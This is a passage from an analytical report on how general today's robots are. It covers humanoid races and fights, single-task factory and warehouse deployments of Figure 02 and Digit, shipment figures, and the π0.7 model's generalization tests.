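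These controllers are more general than Shehata's dancer, since they cover many movements and several kinds of command. However, *Physical AI* points out that reproducing many training motions shows only coverage. A harder test is whether the controller can combine what it has learned to perform a new task. A controller may follow unfamiliar movements well and still need a lot of retraining before it can handle the forces of pushing or carrying something.

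### Races, games and fights in 2025 and 2026

Humanoids improved quickly at athletics between 2025 and 2026. The half-marathon times below are the official winners' times in Beijing, reported in AP's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The other figures are the best results at the World Humanoid Robot Games, also in Beijing, reported in *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (Zhang, Tao and Sun, 2026).

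| Event | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s |
| 400 m | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 |
| Half marathon | 2:40:42 | 50:26 |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m |
| Standing long jump | 1.25 m | 4.83 m |

Humanoid robots' 2026 times for the 100 m, 400 m and half marathon all beat the men's world records, although robots and people race under different rules and conditions.

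In the 2025 half marathon, operators had to guide the robots for the entire race, and only six teams finished, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). A year later, the organizers said that about 40 percent of the robots found their own way along the course. The winner, built by the smartphone maker Honor, was one of them. A remote-controlled Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48:19, but the event's weighted scoring gave the title to the autonomous one. An operator steered the first robot and the winner steered itself, but software moved the legs of both, since no operator could control every joint of a running robot.

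Autonomy also became more common at the Robot Games. The 2025 rules allowed remote control in most events. For 2026, Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* announced that robots had to be fully autonomous in all competitive events except "the 100m and 400m hurdle races". It is unclear whether this exception covers the flat 100 metres, so the rules alone don't establish that the record sprint was autonomous.

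The robots' sprinting also had obvious flaws. AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026) reports that the winner, Tiangong Ultra, waited almost a second before moving in an earlier record run, apparently because it hadn't registered the starting signal. Usain Bolt reacted in 0.146 seconds in his record race. After the final, Tiangong Ultra and several rivals ran into a padded barrier. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports that staff sprayed some of the fallen machines with fire extinguishers and carried almost all the runners away on stretchers.

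Dancing robots had to be autonomous in both years, but only in the limited sense that nobody controlled them during the performance. Beijing Municipal Government's *Street Dance, Samba and More* explains that street-dance robots should replicate the movements of human dancers, so they don't choose their own steps. The pairs events require slightly more autonomy, because each robot has to detect where its partner is.

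Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas gave a similar performance in a video the company released in March 2025, running, crawling, turning a cartwheel and breakdancing. The company said it trained the robot's control policies with reinforcement learning, using reference motions from human motion capture and animation. The movements were therefore rehearsed, but the policies balanced the robot autonomously.

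Fights are less predictable because the opponent moves. In May 2025, China's state broadcaster staged bouts between Unitree G1 robots in Hangzhou. People steered the robots, mostly with game-style controllers, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot fighting leagues, explained*. The operators decided when to strike, and a policy trained in simulation reproduced punches and kicks recorded from professional kickboxers.

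By November 2026, two Unitree robots had fought fully autonomously, according to the company's founder, Wang Xingxing, using a model that processes camera images and makes the decisions. In Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026), Wang says the robots can perform between a dozen and about twenty actions, which could in theory grow to hundreds or thousands. He says the fights have become duller because the robots now stay on their feet after heavy blows.

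Sources disagree about who controls the robots in commercial fighting leagues. The robot maker EngineAI runs a league in which every team uses its T800 humanoid. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., EngineAI's chief executive has said that most of the company's own events are autonomous, and that operators take over only if a robot stays down after a fall or starts tracking something other than its opponent. Roboxing, an independent tracker of the sport, says no league has yet shown a fully autonomous fight under match conditions. EngineAI's league permits remote control, so competing in a match does not show that a robot is autonomous. When a T800 fought a human boxer in San Francisco in September 2026, an operator with a virtual-reality headset chose its movements, and the robot controlled only its balance.

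### Why athletic feats are weak evidence of generality

A robot that dances or fights follows a recording of moves that a choreographer or kickboxer has already worked out. Staying upright while making those moves is still difficult, but the recording removes most of what Chollet's measure counts, which is how far a system has to go beyond its training.

Objects also hardly matter in dancing. Shehata's G1 wore dexterous hands on stage, but its policy controlled nothing beyond the wrists, so the fingers never moved and each hand was just another half a kilogram to balance. The floor mattered a great deal, however, and soft flooring remains an unsolved problem for the G1. ANYmal has a much plainer gait but crossed mud and moss, so it handles a wider range of surfaces than the G1.

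The relay at the 2026 Games suggests that racing is harder for robots when they must also pass a baton and run near others. Tiangong Ultra ran 400 m alone in 38.15 seconds. In the 4 × 100 m relay, Team Tiangong took 4 minutes and 11 seconds to cover the same distance, more than six times as long, and was the only team to complete the race and reach the final. A team member told Zhang and colleagues that handing over the baton was one of the biggest challenges, because large robots on a track 2.1 m wide could easily collide if they followed preset paths at speed.

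An autonomous fight is better evidence of generality than a dance, because the robot has to track an opponent and select a response. But it selects from about twenty prepared actions and has only one kind of thing to watch. The ANYmal system similarly picked among five skills to cross a row of boxes. Wang and Sun would place such a fixed library of skills at the second of their five levels. The Robot Games also included 21 events closer to ordinary work, such as tidying a home and restocking a shop. Success in those is much better evidence of generality than a sprint record.

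Moravec's paradox helps explain why the athletic feats impress people so much. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests and checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and mobility. In sprinting humanoids, mobility has since moved ahead of perception. Their mobility on a flat track is now superhuman, but a robot that can do a somersault may not be able to pick up a sock. In *The jagged frontier gets a body*, the investors Candelon and Asséo (2026) similarly write that the software for balance has advanced rapidly, while the software that turns perception into action is still learning to handle the unexpected.

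Somersaults are probably easier for robots than handling socks because of how the robots are trained. A simulator can reproduce a robot's rigid body and a hard floor quite accurately, and the robot's movement can be scored against a recording at every instant. Socks fold in countless ways, and nobody has a recording of the correct response to each one. People find somersaults much harder than handling socks, so they tend to assume that a robot that can do a somersault can already handle a sock.

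Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, described this mistake in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). He argued that people see one performance and infer the competence that a human with that performance would have. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee, we can safely assume they know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that people don't eat Frisbees. A program that produces the same caption may know neither. The inference usually works for humans, because a person who can dance can almost always open a door too.

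A human shape makes it easier to overestimate what a robot can do. Brooks has argued in later essays that people base their expectations of a robot on its appearance. They expect a robot vacuum cleaner to clean floors, but they expect a machine with a head, two arms and two legs to do more or less everything a person does.

Experiments give this some support. In *Human Expectations of Social Robots* (2016), Kwon, Jung and Knepper found that a robot's appearance and behavior both shape what people believe it can do, and that a few humanlike skills can lead people to overestimate its other abilities. Those skills were social, such as speaking and taking turns, so the finding applies to cartwheels only by analogy.

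Audiences also read motives into humanoid bodies. At the 2026 Games, the robot Tien Kung Omni won a 400 m final with its hands raised near its face, and viewers compared it to a shy person hiding. In Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026), one of the robot's engineers gives a mechanical explanation. The team had designed a human-style arm swing, but swinging the arms fast puts a heavy load on the shoulder joints, heats them and uses a lot of energy. Training in simulation gradually produced the raised-hands posture, which avoids these problems and which no engineer had planned.

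### Balance as a component

Robot makers can answer that a sprint or a dance tests the controller that keeps a humanoid balanced, and that almost all its other skills depend on this controller. A humanoid has to shift its weight to reach a high shelf, and to carry a crate it has to walk with a load in front of its chest. If a single controller can keep the robot balanced through any reasonable movement, the rest of the software only has to decide where the hands and feet should go.

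The American company Figure built its Helix 02 system along these lines. The top level interprets the scene and the instruction. The middle level uses camera images, touch readings and joint positions to set targets for the whole body 200 times a second. The bottom level is a learned controller that turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot upright. According to Candelon and Asséo, Figure says this 10-million-parameter controller replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

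This answer is convincing for controllers that accept many kinds of movement, but much weaker for a policy that contains a single dance. Shehata's G1 needed a separate policy to walk, and the two policies used such different motor settings that getting from the last pose of the dance back to walking was the hardest transition in the project. Adding software on top of the dance policy could not teach it to stack shelves. The training method can carry over, since the same kind of reward, applied to thousands of recordings, also produces behavior foundation models.

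To measure how much such a controller helps, *Physical AI* suggests comparing the data and training that a new task needs with and without it. It also describes a suitable task, carrying an object while walking. A tester would vary the walking speed and the object's position, then its weight, and finally the robot's body, and record how often the object slips or the robot loses its balance. A controller that did well throughout would be general over a wide range of bodily movement, but it would still need other software to recognize the object and decide where to put it down.

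## Humanoids with one job in a factory or warehouse

The best-documented humanoids in commercial use do little more than pick up an object, carry it a few steps and put it down, hundreds of times a shift. Their makers still present them as robots for many kinds of work.

### Loading sheet metal at BMW

Figure's second-generation humanoid, Figure 02, worked in the body shop of BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed three at a time on a welding fixture, a frame that holds parts in position while ordinary industrial arms weld them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time, 90,000 parts and 1.2 million steps over the 11-month deployment. Two robots took part, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025).

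The job had three targets. The robot had to finish each cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. It had to place all three parts correctly, with a tolerance of 5 millimetres, in more than 99 percent of cycles. It also had to work through each shift without anyone pausing or resetting it.

Assembly Magazine points out that Figure did not share how well the robots met these targets. The robots loaded 90,000 parts, or 30,000 sets, in 1,250 hours, which is roughly one set per 150 seconds of running time. At the target of 84 seconds per set, they would have loaded about 160,000 parts. They may still have met the target, because running time may include early tests and waiting for the line, but the totals can't confirm it.

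The totals also suggest less work than "11 months" implies. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months of weekdays for one robot. Figure mentions six months of daily running. Figure also reports "minimal hardware failures" without giving a number, and says the forearm failed most often.

The plant made the job more manageable by keeping the parts in known racks and the fixture in a known place, and engineers built calibration tools so that different robots would perform alike. BMW Group had earlier run a trial of several weeks in which Figure 02 inserted sheet-metal parts into specific fixtures.

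### Moving containers with Digit

Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility Robotics, moves totes, the plastic containers that hold warehouse goods. Its best-known workplace is a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. Wheeled robots bring the totes, and Digit lifts them onto a conveyor. The deployment was already running in June 2024 (Crowe, 2024, *Agility Robotics’ Digit humanoid lands first official job*).

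Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) reports that the robots there had moved more than 100,000 totes by November 2025. That averages about 270 totes per weekday since June 2024 for however many robots were working, or roughly one every two minutes in an eight-hour day. The pace may well have risen over time, so the average could understate Digit's rate by the end of that period.

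Success and intervention rates are even harder to find for GXO than for BMW. Humanoids Watch's *Agility Robotics*, a page from an anonymous tracker, noted in May 2026 that there were no public figures for uptime, interventions, cycle time or cost per move at GXO. A rough cycle time is available for another customer, the auto-parts maker Schaeffler, where Digit takes about a minute to carry each 25-pound basket from a stamping press to a conveyor. It works behind a plexiglass barrier because it can't detect people nearby.

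Agility says Digit has run for more than 65,000 hours across nine customer facilities (Robotics 24/7, *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI*). That is about fifty times the BMW total and good evidence that the robot can keep working, but without a count of failures it doesn't show how much help the robot needed. The business is still small, with revenue of $1.8 million according to Crowe (2026), *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*. In June 2026, The Robot Report described Digit as "in commercial trials".

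### Why a versatile body gets one job

Factories need much higher reliability than demonstrations do. At 84 seconds a cycle, a robot at BMW could complete about 430 cycles in a ten-hour shift. A 99 percent success rate would still leave about four bad loads, and the robot would have to deal with all of them without anyone pausing or resetting it. A 90 percent rate might look impressive in a laboratory, but it would leave about 43. Each cycle involves three parts, and one misplaced part spoils the cycle. If errors on the parts are independent, the robot has to place each one correctly about 99.7 percent of the time to succeed in 99 percent of cycles. Engineers can reach such figures by removing the causes of failure one at a time, but a new task introduces new causes.

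Safety concerns keep the robot in one place. When someone presses the emergency stop on an ordinary industrial arm, its brakes hold it in place. A two-legged robot needs working motors to stand, so cutting the power can make it fall. Digit weighs 143 pounds and may be holding a full basket, so the simplest precaution is to keep people out of its area. But a robot confined to that area can't walk to a second job elsewhere, however versatile its body is.

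Agility intends its next model, Digit v5, to remove this limit. *Agility Robotics Opens 60K Sq Ft Training Facility Near Tesla Optimus*, a July 2026 article, reports that v5 will detect people and no longer need a robot-only zone, and that its launch is planned for fall 2026. The company told The Robot Report (2026) that the robot would be able to "walk out of a fenced area or workcell". If this works in ordinary warehouses, it will expand the range of jobs Digit can do more than a better gripper would.

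The cost of preparation is another reason to give a robot one job. Agility's publicised $300 million in orders comes from a three-year contract for 1,000 robots with an unnamed customer, and depends on the company reaching certain milestones, according to GeekWire. That is about $100,000 per robot per year. A robot at that price has to spend most of its time working, which is easier with one job and a steady supply of totes than with five jobs that each need weeks of setup.

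### What a second task requires

Suppose a warehouse wants its Digit to stop loading a conveyor and start unpacking cartons. The published descriptions of these deployments suggest roughly the following steps:

1. The customer and the maker check that the robot has the reach, grip and speed for the job, and agree on targets like those at BMW.
2. Engineers map the new area and decide where the cartons, shelves, charger and barriers will stand.
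3. They define the workflow and connect the robot to the machines and software around it, so that it starts when a carton arrives and stops when the shelf is full.
4. They teach it the movements. Agility Robotics combines conventional control with demonstrations by remote operators, then trains a policy and refines it through reinforcement learning and simulation.
5. They run the robot on site, record its failures and correct them until it meets the targets. They also have to review safety again, because a different load or route changes what could fall and where.
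6. Staff monitor the robot in normal operation and step in when it gets stuck.

Agility's fleet software, Arc, helps with several of these steps. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *GXO Logistics lays claim to an industry first* lists mapping, workflow definition, daily management and troubleshooting among Arc's functions. Arc also connects to chargers, emergency systems and warehouse software, according to ChoZan's *Agility Robotics*. A second task at the same site can reuse some of those connections.

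Only the fourth step depends mainly on machine learning, and it is probably getting faster. NVIDIA says that developing and testing a new controller for Digit now takes days instead of weeks. But NVIDIA supplies Agility's simulation software, and its claim is about controllers for balance and whole-body movement, not complete jobs. Models trained on many tasks at once, such as π0.7, could shorten the teaching further.

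There is much less evidence that the whole process is getting faster in 2026. Figure delivered its robots to BMW within six months of first switching on the model and reached full deployment within ten, so preparing on site for the first job took about four months. Neither Figure nor Agility has published a comparable time for a second job. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, says the Chinese maker Galbot adapted quickly to new surroundings in a March test at the battery maker CATL, but doesn't say how many days it took.

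BMW does have a second task for a humanoid. In *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka describes the robot picking unsorted parts out of large containers and sorting them into a trolley in the order in which the assembly line needs them. This is harder than loading a fixture, because the parts lie in no fixed position. However, a different robot, Figure 03, is doing this job. It has improved hands, touch sensors and a camera in each palm, and Figure has retired the model that loaded sheet metal. The project therefore shows that Figure can prepare a humanoid for a second job, but not that a customer could give the old robot a new one.

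### How many humanoids have shipped, and for what

Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. Most of them did not go to factories or warehouses. The robot numbers below are calculated from Counterpoint's percentages.

| Use | Share of shipments, first half of 2026 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
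| Entertainment and performance, data production and research | Over 60% | Over 13,000 |
| Service and guidance, for example in shops | About 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

The firm counted another 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter, bringing the year's total above 38,000, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth. In August, Counterpoint forecast more than 50,000 for all of 2026.

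Other firms' totals differ, but not by enough to change the overall picture. IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the first half, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100.

The disagreement about uses is more serious. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports Smart Analytics Global's finding that "industrial and commercial" uses made up more than 70 percent of shipments. Counterpoint's figures for service, manufacturing and warehousing add up to only 37 percent. The two firms must be classifying many of the same robots differently. For instance, a dancing robot rented out for shop openings could count as either entertainment or commercial use.

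Robots shipped to factories also don't always do productive work there. Liu Yang, co-founder of the humanoid maker Infiforce, says in an article from the World Internet Conference (2026) that many "so-called commercial orders" in 2025 were for publicity or data collection. In October 2026, Sellers (2026) reported in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that most humanoids were still in laboratories and showrooms.

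Conventional industrial robots are far more common. China installed 354,000 of them in 2025, according to figures cited by Candelon and Asséo. That was 59 percent of the world total, which implies about 600,000 worldwide. Candelon and Asséo expect newer robots that learn to handle objects on assembly lines at scale within three years, and to give general help at home in 10 to 15. Asséo has a commercial interest in these forecasts because he helps sell AGIBOT's robots in Europe.

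### The dispute over "general-purpose"

Agility calls Digit a "general-purpose humanoid" and defines the term by body shape: two legs, two arms and a torso. Makers argue that a customer can move such a robot between jobs without rebuilding the site, unlike a fixed arm. They also say the training method is reusable, because demonstrations and simulation work equally well for different movements.

The case for calling these robots narrow starts with what the customer receives, which at GXO is a machine for moving totes. Agility cites a second job there, stacking totes on the floor, as proof of "multi-tasking and real-world generalization", but both jobs involve the same object and much the same lift. *Physical AI* warns against counting named tasks for this reason. The product is also narrow by Goertzel's reprogramming criterion. In testimony to the US Senate, Agility described the product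 as a solution for "repetitive material handling tasks", though it still called it general-purpose.

Both descriptions can be true of the same robot, because the makers are describing its body and how they develop software, while the critics are describing the software installed at one site. Digit and Figure 02 work at about the lowest of Wang and Sun's five levels, but they have fairly versatile bodies, and Wang and Sun expected purpose-built ones at that level.

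The label needs some care even as a description of hardware, because Agility's definition doesn't mention hands, which largely determine what a robot can do with objects. Digit's grippers suit totes and baskets, and nothing in its record suggests they could thread a cable or button a shirt. Figure's hands are closer to a person's, but at BMW they only had to hold sheet metal. The company has since tested its newer robots in homes.

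For a buyer, "general-purpose" is mostly a prediction about how much the next task will cost to add. The label would fit Digit as a product, and not just its body, if a warehouse's own staff could give it a new job in an afternoon, rather than each job taking months and a team from the manufacturer. A maker could settle much of the argument by publishing how many hours of skilled labour it took to add a second, third and fourth task to the same robot at the same site.

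## π0.7, one model for many chores and robot bodies

In April 2026 the American company Physical Intelligence announced π0.7, a single AI model that controls robots as they fold laundry, make espresso, build cardboard boxes and peel vegetables. Agility and Figure prepared their humanoids for one job at a time, but Physical Intelligence wants users to be able to add a job by describing it, without recording new demonstrations. So far this works fairly well for short jobs, and for longer ones if a person talks the robot through the steps.

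The robots in π0.7's tests have one or two arms, mounted on a table or a wheeled base, and each arm ends in a simple gripper with two parallel jaws. None of them is a humanoid, so the model never has to keep a robot upright, which is a large part of what Figure's Helix 02 does.

### From describing pictures to moving an arm

A vision-language-action model starts as a vision-language model, a network that has learned from images and text, mostly from the internet. Engineers then train it on recordings of robots so that it outputs movements as well as words. Google introduced the term in July 2023 with its RT-2 model.

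*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how this worked. Over 17 months, people teleoperated 13 robots through simple kitchen tasks more than 130,000 times, and Google trained the model on the recordings. In one test, researchers put a can of Coca-Cola near photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move it to Taylor Swift. The model output a string of numbers that set the gripper's position, angle and opening. The arm moved a few inches, the model received a new picture, and the cycle repeated, often dozens of times per task.

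Taylor Swift did not appear in the robot recordings. The model had learned her face from the internet and how to move a can from the robots. It applied a familiar movement to a new object, or at least a new landmark. Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2, was one of five roboticists who left Google to found Physical Intelligence.

### How π0.7 produces a movement

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters. Roughly 4 billion belong to Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google. Another 860 million belong to the "action expert", a smaller network that reads the larger one's internal signals and turns them into movements. The model receives pictures from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, with a few earlier frames from each. It also receives the robot's joint positions and a written prompt.

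Training on robot data can damage what a vision-language model has learned from the internet. To limit this, Physical Intelligence doesn't use errors in the action expert's output to update the vision-language model. That model instead learns about movement by predicting a compressed code for the same actions.

The model outputs actions in chunks of 50 steps, which cover one second on most of the robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before switching to a newer chunk. Chunks are necessary because one calculation takes 38 to 127 milliseconds, while the robot needs a new command every 20 milliseconds. A simple controller then drives each joint towards its target, much as on ANYmal.

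The action expert generates these chunks by flow matching, which can handle situations where there are several good ways to do something. Predicting the average of what people did in similar situations would be simpler, but it fails in these cases. If half the demonstrators reached to the left of a bottle and half to the right, the average movement would knock it over.

In flow matching, the computer mixes a recorded movement with random numbers, and the network learns which direction leads from the random numbers to the recorded movement. Suppose the recorded target for one joint is 0.8 and the random number is −0.2. The direction is their difference, 1.0, and an equal mixture is 0.3. After a huge number of such examples, the network can estimate the direction for any mixture. To control a robot, it starts from random numbers alone and moves them in the estimated direction in five steps.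 If the estimate stayed at 1.0, the joint's value would go from −0.2 through 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8. The network does this for all the joints and all 50 time steps of the chunk at once. Different random starts can lead to the left or the right of the bottle, but they should rarely lead to the middle.

The training objective is:

max E[log π(actions | observations, context)]

- π is the policy, and π(actions | …) is the probability it gives to the movements in a recording.
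- The observations are the recent camera images and joint positions.
- The context is everything in the prompt.
- E is the average over the training data.
- max means that training adjusts the network's parameters to make this average as high as possible.

The logarithm heavily penalizes a policy for giving a very low probability to something that happened. A probability of 0.9 scores about −0.1, and a probability of 0.01 scores about −4.6. Flow matching doesn't calculate these probabilities exactly, so it maximizes an approximate lower bound on the objective.

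### What is new in the prompt

For most earlier models of this kind, the context was a short instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". Ai, Amin and colleagues added three kinds of information to it in *π0.7*, the paper that describes the model.

Subtask instructions give the next step, such as "open the fridge door". They can come from a person or from a second copy of the network that has learned to pick the next step.

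Subgoal images show what the robot's cameras should see shortly afterwards. A picture of the gripper on a fridge handle can show how to grip it, a detail that a sentence about the door leaves out. While the robot is working, a separate image generator with 14 billion parameters makes a new set of images whenever the subtask changes or four seconds have passed. Generating a set takes 1.25 seconds on four high-end graphics processors, and the arm keeps moving in the meantime.

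The labels describe how well a recorded attempt went, giving its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in a given part of the recording. People assign the scores and mark the mistakes.

These labels let the model learn from bad data. Suppose the training set contains two recordings of a robot reaching for the same cup, one with a clean grasp and one with a fumble. If nothing in the context distinguishes them, the best the model can do is give each a probability of 0.5. Its average score is then about −0.69, and it will fumble half the time. If one recording is labeled "mistake", the model can give each movement a probability close to 1 in its own context, and the average score rises almost to 0. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only about 15 percent of recorded attempts at that task matched.

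Physical Intelligence could therefore train on failed attempts, slow demonstrations and recordings of its earlier models at work, in addition to good demonstrations and videos of people. To check that the labels helped, Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30, 50, 80 and 100 percent, with and without labels. Each addition of worse data improved the results with labels, but more data could make the model worse without them.

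During training, the computer randomly leaves out parts of the context, so the model also works with an incomplete prompt. Only a quarter of the training examples include subgoal images.

### Espresso and laundry without special training

Before π0.7, Physical Intelligence got its best results by training a separate version of a model for each task. It used reinforcement learning to train versions of π*0.6, the predecessor of π0.7, on single jobs such as making espresso, folding laundry or building boxes. Ai and colleagues compared each of these specialists with π0.7, which had no extra training for any of the jobs.

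For an espresso to count as a success, the robot had to dispense and tamp the coffee, lock the holder into the machine, run the extraction, and place the cup on a saucer, in the right order. π0.7 performed about as well as the specialists, and it completed more successful attempts per hour at building boxes and folding varied laundry. It also roughly matched specialist versions at slicing a zucchini, making a peanut butter sandwich and replacing a trash bag. In another set of tasks, the robot had to remember what it had already done, for example to put exactly two scoops of beans into a grinder.

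This is good evidence of breadth, because one set of parameters did work that previously needed many. But it isn't evidence of transfer, because all these tasks were in the training data, which even included recordings of the π*0.6 specialists practising. Legg and Hutter's objection to long lists of tasks, that a machine might contain a separate program for each, applies to this result more than to any of the others.

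### Unfamiliar rooms and awkward requests

Ai and colleagues tested the robot in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. They gave it 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions in a row, such as to tidy objects, open furniture or wipe up spills. With π0.7, the robot followed a high share of the instructions and did much better than with the two previous models, π0.5 and π0.6.

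Another test, on an office desk, varied the wording of requests. All the models could follow "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 was much better than the older ones at indirect requests, such as picking up the object one would use to eat soup. Subgoal images improved its performance further. The network connects an unfamiliar description to a movement it can already make, the same sort of transfer that RT-2 showed with Taylor Swift.

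In the most informative test of how well π0.7 follows instructions, Ai and colleagues asked the robot to do the opposite of what its training data showed. In that data, a robot clearing a table always put trash in the trash can and dishes in a tub. The researchers asked it to throw away seven dishes and utensils and put five pieces of trash in the tub. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the recordings only showed the reverse. A policy that had only memorised what to do in each scene would fail both tests, and the older models did badly. π0.7 did much better, although in the microwave test it depended on the subgoal images.

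π0.7 had probably already learned each movement in these tests, and only the combination was new. Even so, it could change a destination in response to a one-sentence instruction, while the warehouse humanoid described earlier needed an engineer to do that.

### A shirt, and a robot that had never folded one

Physical Intelligence collected most of its folding data with a pair of light arms on a table. It then tried the task on two UR5e industrial arms, a robot with which it had recorded no laundry folding. These arms are much longer and heavier, stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge, and are hard for people to steer precisely.

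On the light arms, human operators usually tilt the gripper to press the fabric against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 instead gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the position of those arms better. So it did more than replay the recorded movements. In the recordings for another task, operators used one arm to hold a bag open and the other to put shirts in. π0.7 bagged the shirts with a single UR5e arm, which is tall enough to drop them in from above.

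For comparison, Ai and colleagues recruited ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice. All had used the light arms extensively, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts with no warm-up.

| | Average progress through the task | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators, 30 attempts | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |

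The shirt started flat on the table. A complete success required three folds, each within 5 inches of the intended line, and full marks for appearance.

Thirty attempts are too few to show that the two success rates are as close as they look. An observed rate of 80 percent in 30 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 63 to 91 percent. The human figure is also slightly odd, since 24 successes out of 30 would be 80.0 percent and 25 would be 83.3 percent. The operators were controlling an awkward machine remotely, and most of them could presumably fold a shirt with their own hands every time, so the comparison doesn't show that the robot folds as well as a person does by hand.

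The transfer is still impressive, though "a new body" overstates it. The training data included the UR5e doing other tasks, such as putting a pouch in a backpack, and other robots folding. Only the combination of folding with the UR5e was new. Bellegarda and Ijspeert's walking policy handled a greater change of body, since it controlled robots absent from its training. But a separate program worked out the joint angles for that policy, while π0.7 worked out the UR5e's joint movements itself.

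A company could save considerable time and money by recording demonstrations on cheap, light arms and using the learned skill on industrial arms, where recording is slower and more expensive.

### Talking a robot through an air fryer

The air fryer experiment tested a longer task that Physical Intelligence had not deliberately recorded. The robot had to open the appliance, pick up a sweet potato, put it in and close the basket. According to *π0.7* (2026), the company's announcement of the model, the robot made a reasonable attempt when given a plain request to load the sweet potato. After a few false starts, it did part of the job but didn't finish.

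Then a person coached π0.7 with one instruction at a time, such as "open the air fryer with the left hand", which worked much better. With coaching, it could also empty an air fryer and toast a bagel, which involves turning the oven's knob and fetching a plate from a cupboard. The older models did very poorly, mainly because they couldn't follow the instructions.

The coach decided what the steps were and when to move on, so coached success shows only that π0.7 can turn unfamiliar instructions into suitable movements. Ai and colleagues then used the recorded instructions to train the part that picks the next step. The robot then did five such tasks on its own, about as well as with a live coach. Nobody had to teleoperate the arms for this training, which is normally most of the work of teaching a robot.

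Goertzel's criterion is who has to make the change, which places this between narrow and general AI. A person who can't program can supply the knowledge by talking, but engineers still have to run the training. The robot keeps the new skill, which fits what *Physical AI* calls persistent capability expansion, but Ai and colleagues do not report how the retrained planner performed on earlier tasks.

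### How new the new tasks were

Physical Intelligence searched its training data at length for anything that could have taught the model about air fryers. It found two recordings from a home in which a robot pushes an air fryer's basket closed, and some recordings of a different arm in DROID, a public dataset. Ai and colleagues add that similar appliances appeared in videos of people. Closing the basket is one of the four steps in the test, so about a quarter of the task had a close precedent. The company says the recordings it found look quite different from what its robot did.

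The same uncertainty affects other results. π0.7 could do several short jobs for which the company had collected no data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, wiping a pair of headphones and spinning a desk fan, but the dataset probably includes many examples of pressing, wiping and turning. The table shows what was new in each experiment.

| Experiment | Place | Objects | Task | Body |
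|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espresso, laundry, boxes | Not tested | Not tested | Familiar | Familiar |
| Instructions in kitchens and bedrooms | New | Probably some new | Mostly familiar actions in new sequences | Familiar |
| Trash and dishes swapped | Not tested | Familiar | Reversed | Familiar |
| Shirt on the UR5e | Not tested | Familiar | Familiar, but from other robots | Familiar, but from other tasks |
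| Air fryer with coaching | New | Almost new | New as a whole, with some familiar steps | Familiar |
| French press, headphones, desk fan | Not tested | New, or used in new ways | New but short | Familiar |

No row contains a robot that was entirely absent from the training data, and the only long new task needed a coach.

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with such a large dataset it is hard to establish which tasks are truly unseen, and that the model may be "remixing" pieces of other tasks. They took one precaution by excluding recordings of earlier models attempting the generalization tests. Their main answer is that this kind of generalization consists of remixing, and that a user who gets the chore done by asking for it has no reason to care where the pieces came from.

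This is a good answer for a user whose robot can do the chore, but it is less helpful for predicting which chores a robot can do, because nobody can easily check whether the data contains the necessary pieces. One of their experiments suggests that having enough different pieces matters a lot. They trained one model without the 20 percent of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20 percent. The first did much worse on new short tasks, though both had the same amount of data.

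The other limit is reliability. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90 percent on familiar tasks, but only 60 to 80 percent on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. At the pace of BMW's production line, a robot with an 80 percent success rate would fail about 86 times in a ten-hour shift. The same rate might be acceptable for a household chore if the failures are harmless and somebody is home to deal with them.

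π0.7 handles a wide enough variety of tasks to fit the third of Wang and Sun's five levels of embodied AGI. It doesn't meet that level's requirement for a full set of senses, because it works from camera images, joint positions and text, and takes no audio input.

### From new homes to new tasks

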